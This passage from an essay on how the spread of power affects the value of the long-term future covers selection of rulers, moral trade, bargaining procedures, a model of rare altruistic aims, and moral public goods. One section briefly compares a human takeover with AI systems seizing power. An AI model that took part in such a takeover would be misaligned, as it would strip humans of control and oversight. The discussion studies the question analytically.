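The discussion so far has treated the sole ruler as a random person, but some people are more likely than others to become one. In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* (2025), MacAskill recommends work to prevent autocracy, and he has argued elsewhere that becoming a global dictator selects for Machiavellianism, sadism and similar traits. If he is right, a sole ruler has worse values on average than a random person, and concentrating power lowers expected value even if the curve doesn't flatten.

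The May reply describes how this selection might work. People seeking power repeatedly have to choose between hurting someone and giving up a chance at more power, so kind people fall behind. A commenter answered that this favours people who are willing to hurt others, not necessarily those who enjoy it. In the same way, baseball players have to run, but people who love running more than anything else take up other sports. Someone who enjoys cruelty may also get a bad reputation and be worse at cooperating, which would slow their rise. The commenter agreed, though, that sadists may seek powerful positions because of what they can do there.

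Habryka accepts some link between power and bad character but thinks selection works mostly on competence, and places Putin at roughly the 90th percentile for evil. Even a weak link can matter a lot when the trait is rare. Selecting one person from eight billion takes about 33 halvings of the population, while narrowing it to the cruellest tenth takes just over three. If 1% of people have truly sadistic values and all of them are in that tenth, a ruler picked at random from it has a 10% chance of being one of them. A commenter on the May reply similarly went from 1% to about 10% by accounting for how often psychopaths seek and find power.

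Replying to MacAskill, Wei Dai was unsure that selection would work like this in future. He suggested that a takeover using AI might depend less on political manoeuvring and the will to dominate people, and more on technical foresight and a sense of how much is at stake. He also argued that dictators should be compared with an average person, whose values he rates fairly low, rather than with an ideal. His point about skills applies best to the head of an AI company, because a head of government, the likelier usurper in nonplus's estimates, would already have reached the top through ordinary politics.

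In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human, because developers can reward good behaviour and monitor AI far more closely than evolution or society did with people. But the comparison that matters is between the humans and the AI systems that would actually seize power. If only those with bad enough values do so, the ones from the group whose values vary more may be worse, even if that group is better on average.

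Suppose, for example, that we score values so that higher is better, and human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores average 1, but we know less about AI values, so their standard deviation is 3. If only humans and AI systems scoring below −1 take over, those humans average about −1.5 and those AI systems about −2.8.

Davidson thinks a sharp cut-off of this kind exaggerates the effect. Whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's freedom than on what they would do with the future. A person could have admirable goals but no scruples about how to achieve them, so a takeover is strong evidence of a lack of scruples but only moderate evidence of bad goals. Davidson makes this point about AI, but it also applies to people who seize power.

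Davidson still worries about humans in particular, because they vary massively in how moral they are. He suspects that anyone willing to take over for the benefit of a small group would be self-obsessed and high in "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Humans are also more likely than AI to act from sadism or revenge. But he agrees with Habryka and Herd that such people often behave badly as a means to an end, and would have less reason to do so once in control. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, though a reader of the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* concluded from the same arguments that a human takeover would be better in expectation.

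Selection has less effect as power spreads. Elected politicians have gone through some of it, and a whole electorate has gone through almost none.

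## Trade and compromise between people with different values

Power holders who disagree can fight, outvote each other, or make deals. If people with good values hold only a small share of power, how much they can achieve depends largely on how well those deals work.

In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals. Paul eats meat, thinks animals don't matter morally, and gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Without either changing the other's mind, Victoria has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul has raised several hundred dollars a year for the poor by giving up meat, which he hardly minds.

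People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. For example, Rebecca plans to spend $1,000 opposing a gun control bill and Christopher plans to spend $1,000 supporting it. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree instead to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can work even if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each will expect the two original donations to have the same net effect as $500 for their own side. Both still expect to gain if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

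Ord counts any trade made possible by differences in moral views as moral trade, even if one side acts only out of self-interest. For example, someone who thinks eating meat is wrong could pay a stranger to stop. Trades like this matter for the long-term future because many power holders may have no moral aims for distant galaxies and may just want a good price for them.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) applies the idea to a struggle over the whole future. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it, even if most habitats disappear. If they fight, each side has a 50% chance of controlling the first general AI. The winner gets everything it wants, which it values at 100, and the loser gets 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. As a compromise, the welfarists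 could remove 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this at about 60. Both sides gain because they care most about different things.

### One galaxy for the majority

In an example from Forethought, most people have common-sense values, and a flourishing society in the Milky Way would give them nearly everything they want. A small minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get a future close to the best they can imagine.

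Suppose the minority is 1% of the population, the majority cares only about the Milky Way, and everyone starts with an equal claim to each of 20 billion galaxies. Without trade, the minority controls 1% of the total, which is worth 0.01 by its own values, where 1 is the value of controlling every galaxy. It offers its 1% of the Milky Way in exchange for the majority's 99% of everything else. The trade raises the majority's share of the Milky Way from 99% to 100%. The minority gets all the other galaxies, which raises the value of its share from 0.01 to almost 1.

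Trade like this produces the flattening curve that the case against small groups depends on. If the minority's values are correct, and the majority would have done nothing valuable with the distant galaxies, then giving people with the correct values the first 1% of power raises the value of the future from about 0 to about 1, and giving them the other 99% would add almost nothing.

A sole ruler has nobody to trade with. A ruler with common-sense values would also want only the Milky Way, but the utilitarians would have no claims to offer in exchange for the other galaxies. A generous ruler might give them the distant galaxies anyway, since the ruler has no use for them. But a ruler who found the utilitarians' plans slightly distasteful could refuse and lose nothing. If the ruler is picked at random from this population and makes no such gifts, the expected value is about 0.01, compared with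 nearly 1 if everyone has a share and can trade.

### Sources of gain

The Milky Way deal works because the two groups value different locations. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar deal in which environmentalists keep Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies.

Groups can also want different kinds of resources. Tomasik imagines one faction that needs stars to power simulations of happy lives and another that needs the iron and carbon in planets. Suppose each faction gets 90% of its attainable value from the resource it prefers and 10% from the other. Splitting both resources equally gives each faction 50% of its attainable value. If each faction instead takes all of the resource it prefers, each gets 90%.

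Some people are more patient than others. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year would give up as many as 19 units of resources in a century for one unit today. Someone who doesn't care when the resources arrive would gain by giving up one unit today for anything more than one unit in a century, so both would benefit from any trade in between. Patient people could therefore gain control of much of the distant future quickly, without waiting for their savings to grow.

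People with different attitudes to risk can make several kinds of deal. Even a very advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so cautious people could sell uncertain claims to people who don't mind the gamble. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes something like insurance. For example, Beth wants to be sure of a decent minimum, while Bill's values are closer to linear in resources. Bill compensates Beth if space resources never become private property, and she gives him part of her holdings if they do. This gives Bill more resources in the scenario where he can do the most with them.

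Two cautious parties can gain from a deal even if they want exactly the same things. In another of Forethought's examples, the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the world. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, because going from 1 to 100 and from 100 to 10,000 each takes two tenfold increases. So both would do better with a treaty that guaranteed each of them 5,000.

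Some agents might prefer the gamble, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. He imagines one who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent a quarter of the possible value, while an even chance of getting all the matter would give it half the possible value in expectation.

Finally, one use of resources can serve two value systems at once. Forethought calls this a *hybrid good*. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they could create a society whose members have both. Hybrids can also change the terms of a bargain. Tomasik imagines one agent that wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants only staples. A simple compromise gives a third of all resources to staples. But if the staple-maker knows how to make staples that contain paperclips, it can offer to do so in return for more than a third of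 the resources, and both agents gain.

### Why linear values gain little

The Milky Way deal works because the majority has little use for the galaxies it gives up. If both groups have linear values and want every galaxy for different purposes, each galaxy one group gains is a galaxy the other loses, so they have nothing to trade unless there is a hybrid good. As Tomasik notes, neither group gains by agreeing on a split instead of gambling on total control, unless the contest itself would waste resources.

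Hybrid goods help, but only up to a point. Two equal parties start with half the resources each, so each achieves half of what is possible by its own values. Trade can at most double that, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out, because nobody can get more than everything. The swap of stars for planets, which took each side from 0.5 to 0.9, was already close to the limit. In general, a party with a share *s* can multiply what it achieves by at most 1/*s*. One of a hundred equal parties could in principle gain a hundredfold, but only if a single good were nearly ideal by the standards of all one hundred value systems. Forethought doesn't expect such a good to exist in most cases. (Large groups may do better by jointly funding something that they all value slightly.)

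Two equal parties gain from filling the universe with a hybrid only if each finds it more than half as good as its own ideal. If the hybrid is 60% as good, each side gets 0.6 of the value of its ideal universe, instead of the 0.5 it would get from splitting the galaxies. If the hybrid is only 40% as good, both would rather split them. With advanced technology, each side's ideal may be so specific that anything else would be nearly worthless to that side. MacAskill's two people who disagree slightly about which experiences are best might then find no hybrid worth making.

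Similar values can even make trade harder. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob want to use the same places and hours of devotion for different gods, and neither thinks anyone can worship both at once. Either could probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other.

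Much therefore depends on how many power holders will have linear values. Few people have them today, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists, which would help altruists buy distant galaxies cheaply. But many more people might come to hold linear views after reflecting with the help of AI, or once they are rich enough to have satisfied all their other wants. Forethought's rough guess is that people with the right altruistic aims would be about ten times as common among those with linear preferences as in the whole population. If they were one person in 1,000 overall, they would be about one in 100 of the people competing for distant galaxies. Trade would still be much better than no trade, but the future would be nowhere near the best one.

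MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments about trade and partial moral agreement led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. Even the weaker claim that the figure is comfortably above 1% does not account for the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a big caveat.

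### Whether people would make the deals and keep them

People seldom trade over moral aims today. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped thousands of voters in different states swap votes, so that a supporter of a minor candidate could vote for a major one in a state where the race was close. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to one main party with donations to the other and send the matched money to charity instead. It closed before matching any donations, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

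Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, and that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal. No contract can settle the second problem. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts reliable and deals very easy to find, which would help mainly with the first problem. Deals over galaxies partly avoid the second problem, because the utilitarians need the legal right to use a galaxy whether or not the majority would have left it empty.

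Other obstacles could remain even if technology improves. Tomasik suggests that opposing campaigns fail to cancel their spending partly because each overrates its own effectiveness and because donors want to show which side they are on. Some people may also refuse a trade on principle, even if they agree it would make the world better. Payment can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat hoping others will pay him to stop, which is close to making a threat.

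A trade that pleases both parties can harm what outsiders value. If neither party holds the correct values, trade might even make the future worse by the standard of those values. Ord thinks this is unlikely to happen systematically, because people's moral views probably cluster somewhere near the truth. This gives some reason to expect that trade won't generally make the future worse, but trade between people whose views are near the truth may still fail to achieve most of the possible value if the best futures are very specific.

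### Markets, bargains, votes and territories

Power holders could compromise in several ways, and these differ greatly in how they treat a minority with large and unusual aims. Suppose there are ten equal power holders. Nine care only about the Milky Way, and the tenth wants to fill every galaxy with flourishing lives. The table shows how good each compromise would be by the tenth holder's standards.

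| Procedure | Value to the tenth holder | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal territories, no exchange | 0.1 | Nothing the others do with their own territory |
| Market in galaxies | Nearly 1 | Richer bidders with other plans for distant galaxies |
| Nash bargaining | Nearly 1 | The others' interest in distant galaxies, and what happens without a deal |
| Majority vote | Anything from 0 to nearly 1 | Whatever the other nine happen to prefer |

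Dividing up *territory* guarantees the minority something, and if nobody else can interfere, no vote can take it away. But it wastes the galaxies that the other nine don't want. Tomasik thinks territory would be easiest to divide before the first spacecraft leave, because a message and its reply could take 110 million years to cross our supercluster of galaxies. The factions could each take a region, or agree on one compromise plan for every spacecraft to carry. With a common plan, nobody could cheat by settling more than their share.

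A *market* lets the minority trade its territory for what it wants most. Forethought imagines an auction of space resources in which people with modest aims bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, while distant galaxies stay cheap. People with unusual aims have an advantage, since few others want the same things. But buyers need something to spend. If a few owners of capital start with nearly everything, an altruist with no wealth can't buy even the cheap galaxies.

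*Nash bargaining* predicts or prescribes the deal that makes the product of the parties' gains as large as possible. A party's gain is what the deal gives it minus what it would get without one. In one version of Tomasik's example, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, so without a deal they can expect 80 and 20 out of 100. If a deal gives the welfarists a value of *w*, the best the ecologists can get is 100 − *w*²/100. The product of the two gains is largest when the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The weaker side gains more than the stronger one but still ends up with much less. How well Nash bargaining protects a minority depends on what the minority would get without a deal, so a group that would get nothing is in a weak position.

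Under *majority rule*, the minority has no secure fallback. The other nine might let it have the distant galaxies because they don't want them, but they could also ban its plans out of mild distaste, since they give up nothing by voting for a ban. In a market, they would have to buy the galaxies to keep them empty. Forethought compares such a ban with the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most people don't much value these drugs, a minority values them highly, and the drugs are arguably not very harmful to society. If the best possible experiences seem strange or repellent to most voters, a ban could remove most of the value of the future.

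Trade can help minorities get some of what they want under majority rule. Ord points out that a senator who holds the balance of power often supports several government bills in return for the one policy the senator cares about most. But this works only if the government needs the senator's vote, and the majority may never need the votes of a permanent minority of one in ten. The minority could instead offer money or territory to the voters who want a ban. However, Tomasik cites evidence that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on another sacred matter.

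The result of a vote also depends on what voters think they are voting on. Forethought warns that people may vote to show loyalty to a group. It also warns that a procedure for giving everyone what they want can differ greatly from one that combines their best guesses about what is right. For example, the first might give each of ten moral views a tenth of the galaxies, while the second might apply the most widely supported view everywhere, so a correct but unpopular view would do better under the first.

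A world government could combine these procedures by putting common rules to a vote, giving everyone an equal claim to distant galaxies, and letting people exchange those claims. The minority would then have many power holders to trade with, but would also need protection against a later vote to cancel its purchases.

### Before or after people become rich

The same procedure can give very different results at different times. Suppose an altruist bargains with someone who wants a comfortable life and, much less urgently, as many monuments in space as possible. Comfort takes a negligible part of cosmic resources and is worth 100 to the monument-builder, while a share *a* of the cosmos for monuments is worth only *a*, which is at most 1. The altruist values only the remaining share, 1 − *a*.

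If the monument-builder and the altruist bargain while both are poor, and would both get nothing without a deal, Nash bargaining maximises (100 + *a*)(1 − *a*). This is largest when *a* = 0, so the monument-builder gets a comfortable life and the altruist gets practically the whole cosmos. If they wait until the monument-builder is already comfortable, comfort is no longer part of the gain from a deal, and the product becomes *a*(1 − *a*). This is largest when *a* is one half, so the altruist loses half the cosmos by waiting. Forethought makes the general point that people may be easy to satisfy now but, once they are very rich, may value further resources linearly and bargain as competitors for them.

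Some deals are also possible only before people know how things will turn out. The United States and China can insure each other only while both might lose. On the figures in Forethought's example, both would accept an even split if each country's chance of winning was between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the favourite would want more than half or prefer no deal. People could also make bets about ethics. Someone who would care far more about doing good if objective moral facts exist could agree to receive resources if a trusted AI judges that they do, and to give up resources if it judges that they don't.

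Bargaining early may also make it easier for people to agree on a fair way of reflecting on their values, because they don't yet know what they would conclude or which method would favour their conclusions. But for the same reason, they could sign away things they would later care about. Forethought considers this a serious danger, but still tentatively favours making some early deals possible, with safeguards. It sees most promise in agreements between major powers to share resources, which are also the hardest to achieve.

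No higher authority could make such powers keep their word, so a country that became sure of winning would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. The two sides might prevent this by growing in step and monitoring each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under nuclear arms treaties, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win outright. Private deals have a different weakness, since courts may refuse to enforce a promise to hand over a fortune that doesn't exist yet.

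## The chance that someone holds rare but valuable aims

A low price for galaxies does good only if someone wants to use them well. If just one person in many thousands would do so, a small group of power holders probably won't include such a person, however freely its members trade.

*The value of moral diversity* (Forethought, 2026) presents a simple model of this problem, credited to William MacAskill, that divides power holders into three kinds. *Bodhisattvas*, named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping others, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with societies of diverse, flourishing beings. *Rivals* want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as filling it with copies of themselves or keeping it pristine. *Easygoers* value additional resources less the more they have, and care mostly about the Milky Way. When space resources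 go to auction, the easygoers bid for nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals buy the rest cheaply.

The value of the future is then the bodhisattvas' fraction of what they and the rivals own. If members of both groups are equally rich on average, that fraction is B/(B + R), where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals. On linear values, the easygoers' home galaxy is too small to matter, even if it is a wonderful place.

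### What each extra holder adds

Suppose each of N holders independently has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. All N are easygoers with probability (1 − p − q)<sup>N</sup>, in which case nobody does anything with the distant galaxies and the value is about zero. Otherwise, at least one holder wants them. Each holder who wants them is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so that is also the fraction the bodhisattvas can expect to own, whether one holder or a thousand are bidding. Multiplying this fraction by the probability that anyone is bidding gives:

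Expected value = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)<sup>N</sup>]

For a sole ruler this is p, and for a very large group it is p/(p + q). Spreading power can therefore multiply expected value by at most 1/(p + q). If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 people, the limit is a factor of 5,000.

The table compares that case with two others.

| Power holders | p and q both 1 in 10,000 | p and q equal but unknown | p is 1 in 10,000, q is 1 in 100 |
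|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

When both rates are 1 in 10,000, ten times as many holders means almost ten times the expected value at first, because each newcomer is another chance of including a bodhisattva. A newcomer could also be a rival, but a rival who joins a group of easygoers only takes galaxies that would have been wasted. By 10,000 holders, the group probably includes somebody who wants the distant galaxies. A new bodhisattva then has to share them with the existing bodhisattvas and rivals, and a new rival takes some away from the bodhisattvas. These effects cancel out on average, so the expected value levels off and adding more holders only makes the result more predictable.

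Nobody knows p or q, however, and the steep part of the curve comes at a different number of holders for each possible value. The middle column of results gives equal probability to six cases, in which p and q are both 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million. Each tenfold increase in holders brings roughly one more of these cases up to its plateau, which adds 0.07 or 0.08 to the average. Gains that depend in this way on how many times the number multiplies are called logarithmic. Forethought expects roughly logarithmic gains up to 100,000 or a million holders and very little after that. (A version with rare actors who can ruin everything by themselves peaks at about 10,000.)

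On such a curve, the drop from eight billion holders to a million is about 0.01, and the drop from a million to ten is about 0.40. This is why the writer considers it especially important to prevent coups by small groups, compared with more diffuse kinds of concentration such as rising wealth inequality.

### How common are bodhisattvas?

The writer estimates p, the chance that someone holds such aims, by multiplying three guesses. The first is that between 0.1% and 50% of people would be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good as they see it. The second is that 10% to 50% of those people would reflect on their values in the right way. The third is that 1% to 100% of those who meet both conditions would have started with the right moral intuitions. Multiplying these gives a range for p from 1 in a million to 1 in 4.

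p is at either extreme only if all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the factors are independent, and every order of magnitude within each range is equally likely, the middle estimate of p is about 1 in 2,000, and there is roughly a two-thirds chance that p lies between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000. With equally many rivals, most of the gain would come well before the number of holders reaches a million.

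Current giving suggests that commitment is towards the low end. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This average could mean that a sixteenth of the money belongs to people who give away all their income, or that everyone gives a little and nobody is really committed. Many donors are also attached to one cause and wouldn't switch if they learned that another did more good. A bodhisattva has to want whatever turns out to be best, even if they don't care about it now. But billionaires can still find plenty to buy for themselves, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people millions of times richer.

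The guess about reflection looks optimistic. People may accept only moral advice that leaves their favourite beliefs alone, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Forethought imagines someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that countless years of ethical thought would convince them to spend the money differently. They would probably buy the present anyway. People who have passed the test of commitment should be more willing than average to accept unwelcome conclusions. They would still have to decide how much to trust their intuitions over simple theories, how to resolve contradictions, and how far to move from their original views. They could reach different conclusions by making these choices differently, without anyone making a mistake.

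The range for starting intuitions runs from 100%, where careful reflection would correct any starting point, down to 1%, where one person in a hundred would start in the right place. Even 1% may be too high. MacAskill's two people, who already differ over which experiences are best, might also disagree about which physical structures produce happiness most efficiently. If nothing draws them towards the same answer, a 1% chance of agreeing seems far too high. Anyone who settles on the wrong answer counts as a rival in the model, so defining the right answer more narrowly lowers p and raises q.

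Much therefore depends on whether moral facts exist. If they do, many people might come to believe them, but Forethought warns that they could seem so alien that few would act on them. If they don't, people would be more willing to act on their conclusions but, for the reasons MacAskill gave, much less likely to agree. Forethought thinks it more likely that humans, aliens and AI systems would broadly agree after reflection, or that hardly anyone would, than that humans would agree only with each other.

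This suggests that p may be either large or tiny, and that intermediate values are less likely than the six equally weighted cases imply. If p and q are both 1 in 4, ten holders are enough to reach the plateau. If p is one in a trillion, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the eight billion people alive is a bodhisattva. The choice between a thousand and a million holders matters a great deal only if p lies between these extremes.

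### When rivals are common

The diversity essay guesses that rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, or at least within a factor of 1,000, because both groups care about distant galaxies, which is unusual. Even a 100-fold difference, well within that range, changes the result. If one person in 100 is a rival and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, as in the last column of the table, the plateau is only 0.01, and a few hundred holders are enough to reach it.

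In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought guesses that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. This implies that about a tenth of all people have linear values, however many of them are altruists, so rivals would be even more common. With p + q = 0.1, the formula becomes 10p × (1 − 0.9<sup>N</sup>). Thirty randomly chosen holders would then achieve 96% of the maximum, which is only ten times what a sole ruler could be expected to achieve. Within the model, someone who accepts this guess has almost no reason to prefer a million holders to thirty. Forethought also says that a few bodhisattvas add little once more than 10% of power holders are rivals.

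The number of rivals could also grow if wealth or reflection gives easygoers linear values, or if new technology lets one person enjoy the resources of many galaxies. Suppose a population has one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, and half of all easygoers come to want distant galaxies. If all the converts become rivals, the plateau falls from 0.5 to 0.0002. If 1% of them become bodhisattvas and the rest become rivals, it falls to 0.01. If everybody has linear values, p + q = 1 and the expected value is p for any number of holders, so spreading power no longer helps. Moral public goods, which Forethought has written about, might still help, since people with incompatible aims may all care slightly about the same thing and agree to contribute to it.

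Selling the galaxies before people change their minds would avoid some of this, but buyers differ in wealth as well as aims. If the two groups were equally common but each rival were ten times as rich as each bodhisattva, the plateau would fall from 0.5 to 0.09. Altruists might catch up by saving more, because they care about future people as well as themselves. But patient people can have selfish or misguided aims too, and an early auction would leave no time for savings to grow.

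The model probably understates the value of what rivals create, which it sets at zero. Suppose a galaxy run by a typical rival is a tenth as good as one run by a bodhisattva. With one rival per ten people and one bodhisattva per 10,000, the plateau rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and the rivals account for nearly all of it. When rivals are this common, the plateau depends far more on whether ordinary large-scale aims are moderately good than on whether anyone has exactly the right ones.

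### Groups that are not random samples

For small groups, expected value is roughly p times N, so unusually good members can make up for a group's small size. Suppose 25 colleagues at an AI company take power, and bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 100 among people like them. If the colleagues' values are independent, the expected value is about 0.20. For 25 random people, with both rates at 1 in 10,000, it would be 0.0025. Matching the colleagues would take about 2,500 random people.

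But close colleagues are unlikely to be independent. If all 25 share their leader's values, there is only one chance of a bodhisattva, and the expected value drops to 0.01. That is still better than 25 strangers, as long as taking power doesn't select against bodhisattvas. If it does, the group may do worse than a random one of the same size. According to the diversity essay, this kind of selection probably strengthens the case for spreading power more widely than the model alone supports.

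### Whose values count as correct?

The model scores the future by its writer's own considered values. Someone who wants the universe full of copies of himself would see the bodhisattvas as rivals, but he would have the same reason to want many power holders. A random sole ruler would almost certainly ignore the distant galaxies, so if 1 in 10,000 people hold each aim, a supporter of either can expect 0.0001 from such a ruler and 0.5 from a million holders. The argument for including more people therefore doesn't depend on which aim is right.

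This argument fails for people who want space left untouched. They would do very well under a ruler who ignored space, but a large group would probably include someone who wanted to settle it.

The model's result also depends on the correct values being linear. Forethought reports that MacAskill expects his values after reflection to be closer to common sense if people's values don't generally converge. In that case he might be an easygoer, and a future that the model scores near zero could be close to the best possible by his standards.

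### If almost nobody wants what matters most

In the model, a large enough group of power holders has a good chance of including someone with a given rare aim, but the best aims might have no supporters at all. Human tastes developed for life on Earth. Advanced technology could create kinds of minds and experiences that nobody has imagined, and some might be many orders of magnitude better than anything people now want. For example, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain could instead make up the brains of about 430 rats, or a small part of one gigantic mind. If happiness is what matters, the human arrangement would produce the most of it only by a remarkable coincidence. Yet people are fond of human minds and may have little interest in replacing them with something stranger. If variety is what matters, people could also lose nearly everything by filling the galaxies with copies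 of one pleasant society.

Suppose only one person in 100 billion would choose the best use of resources. Even if everyone alive held power, the chance of having one such person would be about 8%. If 1 in 10,000 people were rivals, that person would have to compete with about 800,000 of them, and the expected value would be one ten-millionth of the maximum.

Someone who thinks value depends on what people want might object that a thing nobody wants can't be enormously valuable. One reply is that people can be wrong about what they would want if they understood it better, and that a few might want it very much. But people might also learn everything about these strange futures and still be indifferent between them. In that case, they would lose nothing by not creating those futures.

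Another objection is that rare things become common when people aim for them. As Forethought points out, very few ways of shaping metal produce a working aircraft, yet aircraft are everywhere. But this happens only if somebody wants the result. Forethought also considers whether people might create great value while pursuing other goals. Almost any large project requires knowledge and engineering, which may be good in themselves. But people who want these only as a means would probably produce less of them, just as someone who buys books because reading is useful will end up with far fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. People looking for pleasure might also discover the best experiences, unless a human would have to become a different kind of being to have them. Forethought concludes that such side effects could make the future very good by today's standards but are unlikely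 to bring it close to the best possible.

Support for an idea can also grow. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) discusses a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who argue that society benefits when some people explore unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may eventually be recognized as real advances, as opposition to slavery was. A bodhisattva who can persuade others is worth much more than one who can only buy galaxies, because each convert raises p. But people with mistaken visions can also make converts, many of whom would be rivals.

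## Goods that many people value slightly

When everybody wants the distant galaxies for a private project, an auction among a million power holders leads, on average, to a future no better than rule by one of them picked at random. But if they all care slightly about the same thing, the auction may lead to a far better future than the single ruler would.

A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. An end to factory farming is one example, and a distant civilisation of flourishing strangers could be another. Nobody can sell such a good by excluding people who don't pay, because someone who wants factory farms gone gets their wish whether or not they helped to close them. Harbour fees, by contrast, may once have paid for lighthouses, because ships that used the port had to contribute.

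### From poverty relief to redistribution by consent

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman described this problem in private charity. Someone distressed by poverty benefits from its relief just as much when somebody else pays for it. Everyone might therefore be willing to give if everyone else did, but give less without that assurance. Public pressure can provide the assurance in a small community, but Friedman thought this was much harder in large, impersonal societies. Though generally hostile to government programmes, he accepted taxation to guarantee the poor a minimum standard of living.

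*Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (Hochman and Rodgers, 1969) models the same idea. Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff's income rises. Up to a point, Mutt gains more from Jeff having another dollar than from keeping it, so a transfer makes both of them better off, and nobody has to weigh Jeff's gain against a loss to Mutt. Mutt would probably give the money voluntarily if they were the only two people, but when there are many people like Mutt, each can wait for the others to give. Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this problem may be the reason governments exist. Through government, people who care about the poor can choose a tax that all of them must pay.

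The rich may support a tax that helps the poor even if they care too little about the poor to donate. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom of 1,000 nobles and a million peasants, where each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. But each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together, so he cares about each peasant only a millionth as much as himself. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. A law that makes every noble pay a dollar costs him the same but sends the peasants $1,000, which is worth ten times as much to him as the dollar he gives up, so he votes for the tax even though he wouldn't donate.

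Christiano was arguing against the libertarian David Friedman, who thought that if most people wanted to feed the hungry, kind people would do it without the state. Forethought points out that David's father, Milton, had already described the problem this view overlooks.

### A hundred trillion dollars

Forethought applies the argument to a society of 10 billion people with $100 trillion between them. They can buy three kinds of goods, all at $1 a unit. *Basic goods* are things like food, shelter and personal luxuries. *Private projects*, such as simulated copies of oneself, matter only to the person who wants them. The *shared good*, perhaps new civilisations full of joy and beauty, matters slightly to everyone. Each person's utility is

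u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)g

where x and y are the dollars that go to that person's own basic goods and private projects, and g is the total that anyone spends on the shared good.

A dollar of private projects always adds 0.025. An extra dollar of basic goods adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. A dictator who owns everything therefore buys $400 of basic goods and spends the rest on private projects. The shared good adds only five trillionths per dollar, 5 billion times less than a private project, so the dictator spends nothing on it, however rich they are.

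If the money is instead divided equally and everyone decides alone, each person has $10,000 and faces the same returns as the dictator, so each spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on private projects. Across 10 billion people, that is $4 trillion for basic goods and $96 trillion for private projects. More people have basic goods and different projects get built, but still no one funds the shared good.

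Finally, suppose everyone signs a binding agreement to contribute equally. Each dollar a person contributes then comes with a dollar from everybody else, so the shared good receives $10 billion. That adds 10 billion × 5 trillionths = 0.05 to the person's utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on a private project, so nobody buys private projects any more. It is also more than a dollar spent on basic goods adds once x passes 100, where 1/(2√x) falls to 0.05. Everyone therefore spends $100 on basic goods and contributes the other $9,900.

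| Who decides | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with a binding agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

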